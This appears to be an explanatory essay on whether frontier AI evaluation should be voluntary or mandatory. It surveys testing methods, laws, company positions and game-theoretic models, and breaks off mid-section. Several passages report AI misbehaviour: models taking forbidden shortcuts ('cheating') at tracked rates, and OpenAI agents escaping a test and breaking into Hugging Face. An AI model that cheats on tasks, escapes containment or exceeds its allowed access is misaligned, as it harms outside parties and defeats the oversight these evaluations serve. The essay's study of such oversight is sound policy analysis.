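# Voluntary or Mandatory Evaluation of Frontier AI: The Debate and the Evidence

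## What an evaluation regime is, and how voluntary and mandatory ones differ

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. It also covers how a model behaves without supervision and how well its safeguards hold when users try to get round them. An evaluation regime is the set of laws, contracts and understandings that determine who runs the tests, on which models, and what happens after a bad result. A regime is voluntary if a developer can decline or leave it without breaking the law, and mandatory if the law requires testing, disclosure, audit or approval and sets consequences for refusal. Britain and the United States founded government testing bodies in November 2023. Both depend on developers' consent, and the debate is about whether that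 is enough.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps changing, lawmakers need a definition they can write into law. New York's statute covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress on emergency shutdowns that would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security uses a model's abilities instead. Agencies are to build a classified benchmark of hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides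 which models are covered, according to *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

Anyone can apply a threshold based on computing power before running any tests, but it misses smaller models with dangerous skills. A threshold based on ability covers the right models, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold for testing.

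### What the tests measure

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in its first year, gives a good, plain account of evaluation work. The institute tested whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks (misuse), whether they could carry out long chains of actions in ways that might limit human oversight (autonomy), and how strong their safeguards were. It also studied effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate what people believe.

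The cheapest method is a set of questions. The model answers them, a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists, and testers calibrate the grader against human experts' scores. To test hacking and autonomy, testers give the model software tools and a practice computer system containing a hidden "flag" that it can reach only by breaking in. Expert red-teaming is slower. Specialists try to get the model's help with each step of a crime, or give it a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and watch how far it gets. Uplift studies are the slowest. Researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to showing what a government wants to know, whether the model makes a dangerous person more dangerous.

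All these methods show only what testers managed to draw out of the model in the time they had, and a determined attacker may draw out more. Testers therefore rewrite their prompts, train the model further on the task, remove its safeguards and connect it to extra software. UK AISI said in that first year that it was still far from drawing out everything a model can do, and it thought the science was not mature enough for an outside test to certify a model as safe. This matters for licensing, which depends on someone being able to tell whether a model has passed.

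Time is the other constraint. UK AISI planned its work in three rounds, with a worrying result in one round triggering the next. The first, automated round would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The second would take another week or two of testing, and the third, with full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, would take several weeks. At that pace, the 30-day maximum in the American order would fit the first two rounds but probably not the third.

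Evaluation results are seldom a plain pass or fail. Scale AI, a data company, built a chemistry test called DualChem with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends, and that Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

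Other tests measure how models behave. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counts how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Neither set of scores is enough to decide whether a model should go on sale. Someone must also set a threshold beforehand and decide what happens when a model exceeds it.

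### The choices inside "voluntary or mandatory"

An evaluation regime involves at least six choices: whether anyone tests the model, who tests it, what standard they use, what access they get, whether the public sees the results, and whether a bad result can stop the release. A government can make each choice separately, and existing arrangements combine them in ways that the usual labels, "voluntary" and "mandatory", don't show.

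Developers do much of the testing of their own models. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, companies also agree to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company therefore picks its own evaluator, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Under the June executive order, by contrast, the government sets the standard and keeps it secret, and developers decide whether to have their models tested against it.

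Access also varies, and a voluntary arrangement can give evaluators more of it than a mandatory one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes contracts that OpenAI announced in November 2026 with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, their staff may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the engineers. No statute obliges OpenAI to allow any of this. New York's law is mandatory, but its main requirement is that a developer publish a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk.

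Publication is a separate matter, because a government body may test a model thoroughly and tell nobody outside. Customers and rival governments then can't easily tell whether the model was tested. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models by August 2026, when Congress began to ask why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### From guidance to licensing

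Evaluation regimes range from giving developers advice to requiring them to get permission. The list below orders them by how much a developer can refuse, which is different from how much anyone learns about the model.

Guidance is the weakest form of regime. A government or standards body describes good testing, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it, though a court hearing a negligence claim might use the guidance to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

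In a public commitment, the company itself makes a promise. The accord is a commitment of this kind and is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported, and the accord gives nobody the power to punish them for that. Breaking a promise may be riskier than never making one. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. He relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and he calls the company's safety assurances deceptive, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered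 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. If the attorney general's theory succeeds, ordinary consumer law will make voluntary promises partly enforceable, and cautious lawyers will have a reason to advise their clients to promise less.

A testing agreement is more specific, because the developer gives a named body access to named models. CAISI had made such agreements with several leading developers by 5 May 2026, according to a client alert from the accountancy firm EY. A developer can decline without breaking the law or delaying its release. However, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on the June order, suggests that the risk of national-security scrutiny and reputational damage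 could make taking part nearly compulsory in practice. This is a lawyer's forecast, and only the treatment of a developer that refused could confirm it.

Required disclosure is the first form with a legal penalty of its own. The developer writes its own safety framework (its policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of danger), but it must publish the framework and report serious incidents. In New York, a company that refuses faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but its model stays on the market. For a firm just over the law's revenue threshold, the larger sum is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

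A required audit has an outsider check whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American policy group, wants audits for all frontier developers, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported. A developer that refuses the auditor access is in breach and faces whatever fine the statute sets. An audit differs from an evaluation in that it checks compliance, so an auditor may find that a company fully followed a weak framework.

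In a mandatory government test, officials examine the model themselves before release. The nearest American example is a bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. A developer that withheld its model from the NSA could not lawfully release it, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. That last requirement brings the bill close to a licensing system. A milder law could require the test but let the company decide whether to release the model.

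Licensing forbids a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it. Under a strict licensing rule, the developer must wait for as long as the authority has not decided, whereas the Gottheimer bill lets it go ahead if the government misses its deadline. The June order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

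Some proposals would instead let the state act after release. The shutdown bill in Congress would allow the Homeland Security Department to order a slowdown or halt after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This power would do little about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because no order can recall the copies.

### One model under two regimes

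Suppose a company finishes training a model, Heron, and that under either regime government testers would find that it can break into a well-defended network on its own when its safeguards are removed.

The American regime is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists its steps, and Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the White House made it final in August 2026. Under a regime like this, the company runs its own tests on Heron and then decides whether to approach the government at all. If it does, officials measure Heron against the classified benchmark and designate it a covered model. The company may then give them access for up to 30 days before it shares Heron with "trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government choose together. The testers find the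 hacking ability and tell the company, which then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, hold Heron back, offer it only to vetted customers, or release it on the planned day. If the company had expected bad news, it could have chosen not to approach the government, and the public might never have known that there was a choice.

Under a licensing regime, the company must apply for a licence before it can sell Heron. It hands over its test results and plans, along with a version of the model without safeguards if the authority asks for one. The testers make the same discovery, but now the authority decides what happens next. It can refuse the licence or approve Heron on conditions, for instance that only vetted security firms may use the hacking functions. The company can repair the model and apply again, or appeal, but releasing Heron in the meantime is an offence.

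The drawback is that models that turn out to be harmless wait in the same queue, which gets longer when the authority is short of staff. (CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.) The testers may also miss the ability altogether. In that case, the company releases Heron on its own assurance under the voluntary regime, while under the licensing regime the state approves the release based on tests that UK AISI did not think could support a certificate.

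Neither version of the Heron example covers the weeks before the model's release. Developers use new models internally, often well before release, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and undergoing an internal test. An evaluation regime that starts at release, whether voluntary or mandatory, is too late for that kind of accident.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

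American federal policy was the least settled. Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and members of both parties backed bills for compulsory rules. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considered the scope and timing of any law still uncertain with a Republican president.

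| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Developers submit models by agreement; bills for compulsory review and audit are pending | Testing agreement |
| California | Large developers must publish safety frameworks; developers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Required disclosure |
| New York | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours, start on 1 January 2027 | Required disclosure |
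| European Union | The AI Office may demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Required disclosure, with a power to test |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; UK AISI tests models with developers' consent | Testing agreement |
| China | Under rules of 2023, public generative AI services able to sway opinion need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the state | Required assessment and filing |

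## The arguments for each side, and who makes them

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each called in writing for outside testing and for a body that could limit access to dangerous models. The Trump administration publicly resisted anything like the approval system for drugs. By late 2026, then, the dispute no longer set companies against regulators. Several companies have changed their positions, but the arguments have changed little. Most are predictions about how developers and governments will behave under a given rule, so evidence can count against them.

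### The case for voluntary testing

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two American writers on AI policy, propose a voluntary scheme in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). Developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered critical systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could use an existing fund to help local governments and companies check and repair their networks. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

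Voluntary evaluation is appealing partly because it doesn't require Congress to pass a law. Ball and Frazier doubt that existing law lets the president order developers to submit models. The most likely basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, but they think none of the Act's powers neatly fits compelled disclosure of a model. A lasting mandate would probably need a new statute.

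The most familiar argument for voluntary testing is speed. A company or testing body can rewrite guidance in weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants compulsory testing, but his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives a good example for the voluntary side. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for future models, requirements of little value were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were left out. The 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, but he says Anthropic saw the pattern several times. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, whereas a company bound by statute would have had to keep complying.

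Supporters of mandates answer that a legislature can put the duty to test in the statute and leave the details to an agency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, works this way. It would give a federal official 180 days to write rules on what safety frameworks must contain and who may verify them, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). However, the summary mentions only a power to raise the thresholds of computing power and money that determine which developers the law covers. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, the official will need to lower those thresholds. Delegation therefore answers the speed argument only if Congress delegates the right powers. The speed argument would fail if an agency replaced outdated tests about as often as voluntary bodies did.

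Flexible rules also suit an unsettled science. If nobody knows which tests predict harm, a law that names particular tests may oblige companies to run bad ones. Industry groups said much the same to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that collected comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that TechNet, a trade group, considered it premature to mandate independent audits, and that the health insurer association Blue Cross Blue Shield called outside audits immature as a way to detect bias. These comments covered AI of all kinds and came from whoever chose to write in, so they show that people held a view and not how widely. (A representative poll would fix the second problem, but it would still measure support for required testing and say nothing about whether testing works.)

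The gap that the trade groups described still existed for frontier models in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal rules and found that it specified the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions the plan depends on.

NTIA answered that a legal requirement creates a market for better evaluation. In the policy framework it published alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) admits that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist and suggests how to begin without one. Developers would test their own models, and within six months of the law's enactment they would have to engage an outside evaluator to publish a reasoned opinion on their risk report. An evaluator can write such an opinion without an agreed pass mark, so immature science is a fairly weak objection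 to required evaluation and a much stronger one to licensing. A good test of the objection would be to give several competent teams the same model and the same amount of time to evaluate it. If they agreed on how dangerous it was, the science would be more settled than critics of mandates claim.

Developers also have the models and much of the expertise. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, told NTIA that the government should let industry assess itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire world-class staff and pay for computing. He thinks it would at first have to consult the leading laboratories to develop its tests.

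This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to developers' staff and systems, but a weaker one for letting a company judge a model it wants to sell. Hassabis himself wants the body to eventually write its own tests and withhold them from developers, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. Governments also know things that developers don't. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would require review by the NSA, said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported.

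UK AISI's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, show that officials can run demanding evaluations once they have access. Ball and Frazier note that the officials found the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. But Anthropic had already judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the officials confirmed a developer's finding. Cases in which officials found a grave danger that the developer had missed would be stronger evidence against leaving evaluation to developers.

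The fourth argument is that companies will be less candid with officials if the flaws they disclose could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit. Their lawyers will advise them to write less down, and testers will learn less. Ball and Frazier have a similar worry, that developers would conclude that cooperating leads to leaks unless CISA guarded information about models as carefully as it guards security researchers' reports of software flaws.

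A law can protect honest reports and still punish lies. Anthropic proposes to exempt incident reports from public-records laws, ban intentionally false statements about required evaluations, and protect employees who report dangers. Keeping evaluation voluntary also gives developers less legal protection than it seems to, since California's attorney general is already using OpenAI's own safety assurances against the company. From January 2027, New York's law should provide some evidence about whether legal duties make developers less candid. Several developers already give outside evaluators deep access by contract. The argument that mandates reduce candour will look stronger if those developers narrow that access or publish less detailed reports once the duties begin, and weaker if nothing changes.

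### The case for compulsory testing

Supporters of mandates argue that developers can refuse voluntary testing, so the model that most needs a test may never get one. In comments to NTIA, the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, called voluntary evaluation insufficient, and a company named Protofect said that firms have few incentives to buy outside audits unless the law or their customers demand them. A recent international pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, shows that consent can be uneven. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had made clear how the signatories' promises would be enforced.

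Ball and Frazier reply that refusal damages a company's reputation. They imagine the headlines if a company skipped federal testing and a wave of cyber-attacks followed, or if it released a powerful model days before an election and people then blamed the model for a disputed result. This damage depends on the public finding out about the refusal.

Developers may also fear what the government will do next. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But this is evidence that companies cooperate when they fear compulsion, not that they cooperate by choice. Ball and Frazier appeal to the same fear when they tell developers that a voluntary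 framework is the most likely way to keep a mandatory one "off the table". The claim that refusal has no consequences would be weaker if a leading developer openly declined testing and lost customers or investors over it, with no threat from the state.

A company that agrees to testing this year can change its mind next year. According to Anthropic, one merit of SB 53, California's disclosure law, is that developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. A promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes much harder to keep once a company has built one and wants to sell it.

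Governments withdraw rules too. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI testing under a 2023 executive order, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. But a president acting alone can cancel an executive order and not a statute, so the example is a reason to distrust mandates by executive order more than mandates by law. The freedom to withdraw promises also let Anthropic correct badly chosen requirements. We would need to know which promises companies change. If they mostly tightened them, or replaced each one they dropped with something equally protective, the case for fixing them in law would be weaker.

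Competition may make promises harder to keep. A company that spends an extra month testing and repairing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A mandate would impose that delay on every company it covers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Hassabis has warned of a "race to the bottom", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and theorists have built formal models of such races.

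No national law covers every AI developer. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) argued that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from the burden on their American rivals. To address this, Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model offered in the US market, wherever it came from. That might work for products sold by subscription, but it would do little about open-weight models that people run abroad.

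A more hopeful reply is that customers may prefer the careful firm. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that technical leadership will matter little if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He was arguing for regulation, but if he is right, a company should already have a commercial reason to test well. If sales data showed that companies lost no business to faster rivals when they postponed releases for safety testing, then caution would be less of a competitive disadvantage than supporters of mandates think.

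The last argument is based on companies' record so far. Researchers have graded companies against their promises, and the scores varied widely. In an early complaint, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, told NTIA that the industry's "sparse patchwork" of voluntary measures was not enough. OpenAI took the opposite view in the same consultation, at least for pre-deployment testing.

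A defender of voluntary regimes can blame broken promises on vague drafting. Nobody can say whether a company kept a promise to test "appropriately", and specific promises with dates might do better. The White House accord is a small test of this. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline. If all six companies meet the deadlines and outsiders can confirm it, the argument from broken promises will lose some force. It would lose more if companies under a legal duty turned out to comply no better than volunteers.

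### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes testing that is voluntary at first and mandatory later. He would base the system on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal commission. A similar body for AI would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, and would update its evaluations perhaps every three months. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's testing had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger seemed to justify it.

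Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. He thinks developers will want to take part because being tested will show that a company matters.

The plan's advantages are that testers could revise their methods quickly and that refusal would eventually have consequences. Its weak point is the move from one stage to the next. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests work well enough, or on what evidence. Companies that fund the body and help write its tests could delay that decision for years.

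The companies have begun to build something closer to the first stage alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on those in finance. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* has since described a plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Without a federal supervisor, the body would have no power to keep a model that failed evaluation off the market.

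### Changes of position, and what each company might gain

The main proposals differ most on who could stop a release.

| Proposal | Who tests | Can a developer refuse? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier | CAISI | Yes | The developer |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies | At first | The developer at first; later the body, by failing a model |
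| OpenAI, as set out by Lehane | Independent assessors | No | Left open |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | No | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Gottheimer's bill | NSA | No | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline |

OpenAI has moved furthest toward supporting mandatory rules. In August 2025 it asked California to treat any developer with a CAISI testing agreement as complying with the state's requirements, which would have let a voluntary agreement substitute for a legal obligation. By June 2026, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, it wanted a federal framework with CAISI as the main safety institution. That August it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). In a September post, Lehane said that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and endorsed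 four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors.

Lehane says that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Another possible explanation is embarrassment, since the August and September statements came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the company good reason to welcome regulation in public. But the June blueprint came before the break-in, so embarrassment can't explain the whole change. OpenAI has also been selective in its support. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes OpenAI's objection to the AI language in a bill that Anthropic supported, though Lehane says OpenAI backs the independent audits under consideration in that state.

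Anthropic's position has changed more gradually. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk, because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. In 2025 the company backed disclosure laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought that models like Mythos had made the risks clear enough to justify a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

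Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the government could not block a model over automated AI research. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

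The word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle. An evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but it usually can't show that anyone is about to try. A judge who read the word strictly might have to let a very dangerous model go on sale.

The draft would also forbid any other federal agency from suspending a model. This would protect Anthropic against a repeat of June, when Washington forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. But a rule against arbitrary suspension would be reasonable anyway, and Anthropic's June framework had already listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state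 rules only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. A company spokesperson told The Business Times that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves the initial decision to release a high-risk model to the developer, who has a strong incentive to release it. The government could still halt deployment afterwards.

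Critics of the large laboratories suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting the firms they were supposed to restrain. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires. Start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. The industry proposals partly answer this objection by exempting small firms. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

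At that size, the price of an audit is not much of a barrier. In its comment to NTIA arguing against required audits, the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is less than 0.2% of $500 million. Delay could hurt a rising competitor more, especially if it had one important model and its established rivals had several. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when OpenAI made its September appeal, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A single federal standard would give their investors one set of rules to assess instead of several. Trade groups that oppose mandates also have interests, since their members would pay for the audits and wait for the results.

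## What formal models predict

Whether competition discourages testing depends on a few quantities, such as how much business a careful developer loses and how much of the damage from a bad release the developer bears. A formal model represents these quantities as numbers or variables and derives what self-interested companies would do. It shows which facts the argument depends on, but it can't predict how OpenAI or Google will behave.

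### A game with two developers

The numbers in this game are invented. Developers A and B are each about to release a model and expect to earn 10. Testing costs the tester 1. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests reaches the market first and takes an amount g from the rival. Each untested release also costs both developers 3, through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. If g is 4, the outcomes are:

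| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 2, B gets 11 |
| A skips | A gets 11, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by skipping the test, whether or not B tests. It gets 11 instead of 9 if B tests, and 4 instead of 2 if B skips. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 4 each, although each would have gotten 9 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

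A developer that skips testing gains g and saves the testing cost of 1, but loses 3 from the damage its own release causes, so its net gain is g minus 2. When g is below 2, each developer tests without any law, even if its rival doesn't. When g is 4, the expected penalty must exceed 2 to make testing worthwhile. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 8. At the same odds, a fine of $3 million, the maximum under New York's disclosure law, would offset a net gain of only $750,000.

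The result depends heavily on the 3, the damage a developer bears from its own untested release. If that figure were only 0.5, the developer would skip testing even when g was zero, because the test would cost more than the damage it expected to suffer. Frontier developers probably bear only part of the harm they could cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, though OpenAI now faces a lawsuit. Liability law can raise the developer's share. The size of g is harder to judge. Chris Lehane's claim that people adopt AI they trust implies that g is small, or even negative.

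Developers also release models repeatedly, which strengthens the case for voluntary evaluation. Suppose each developer tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips. A developer that skips now gains 2 but loses 5 in every later round, so it will keep testing even if it gives each round half the weight of the one before. But this works only if rivals can see who skipped, and if no single release is valuable enough to end the competition.

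### Fear of a law

Developers may also test voluntarily to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this for agreements between regulators and polluters. Suppose a law would cost a firm 10 and has a 30% chance of passing if there is no agreement. The firm's expected cost is 3, so it should accept a voluntary measure costing up to 3 if doing so prevents the law. At a 60% chance, it should accept one costing up to 6. Segerson and Miceli find that agreements generally produce more pollution control when the law is more likely to pass.

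They also find that a single firm and its regulator can always reach a deal that benefits both, partly because a voluntary scheme can be more flexible and therefore cheaper than a law. Suppose the scheme gives the same protection as the law at half the cost, and the law has a 30% chance of passing. A regulator who waits for the legislature can expect, on average, 30% of full protection, while the firm would be willing to pay for up to 60% to avoid the law. Any level in between benefits both. If the law had at least a 50% chance of passing, the firm would be willing to pay for full protection, although it might bargain for less.

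The model assumes that firms want to avoid the law, which is only partly true of frontier AI firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for federal legislation, and a federal law that overrode stricter state rules might save them money. They do have reason to fear a harsher law, such as a strict licensing system, or sudden executive action. The model would predict OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 after the June export-control order. Many environmental policy scholars have studied such threats, and Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that some of them think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

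Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed, but companies can lobby to reduce it. They can also sign an agreement and then break it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, builds both possibilities into a model in which the only punishment for a broken promise is a later law. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x]

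Here C(B) is the cost of what the firm promised, C(L) is the cost of complying with the law, and x is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken that law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future costs. If the law would cost 10, lobbying would cost 2 and δ is 0.5, the firm keeps promises that cost up to 6. It might still make a promise that costs 8 in order to delay the law. If δ is 0.25, the limit falls to 3. A developer that thinks the next year will decide the AI race has a low δ, so its promises are least reliable when competition is most intense.

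Lobbying also makes the law worse. In Glachant's model, a legislator who gives 70% weight to public welfare and 30% to campaign contributions passes a law that requires environmental improvements only until another dollar of benefit costs 70 cents. The best law would require them until it cost a full dollar. If voluntary agreements were perfectly enforceable, they would always do better than this weakened law, because the firm would agree to do more to avoid the cost of lobbying. Without enforcement, either can do better. When Congress resists lobbying, agreements do better than legislation if firms are patient. The pattern reverses when Congress is easily lobbied.

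All this assumes that the regulator can get a law passed if a developer breaks its promise. With federal legislation still uncertain at the end of 2026, a developer could reasonably doubt that the regulator could do so.

A threat against a whole industry also encourages free-riding, because each firm would prefer that the others act to avert it. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax, and find that some firms still have a reason to take part. Partial participation is enough for pollution, where one firm's extra cuts can make up for another's emissions. It is much less reassuring for AI, because thorough testing by six companies does not make a seventh company's dangerous model safer.

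### Silence as bad news

Even without a law, customers might punish untested models if they took missing test results as a sign of danger. Milgrom (1981) proved a strong version of this idea in *Good News and Bad News*, and he credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows facts about a product's quality. He can hide them but can't misstate them, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. Under these assumptions, the salesman will reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

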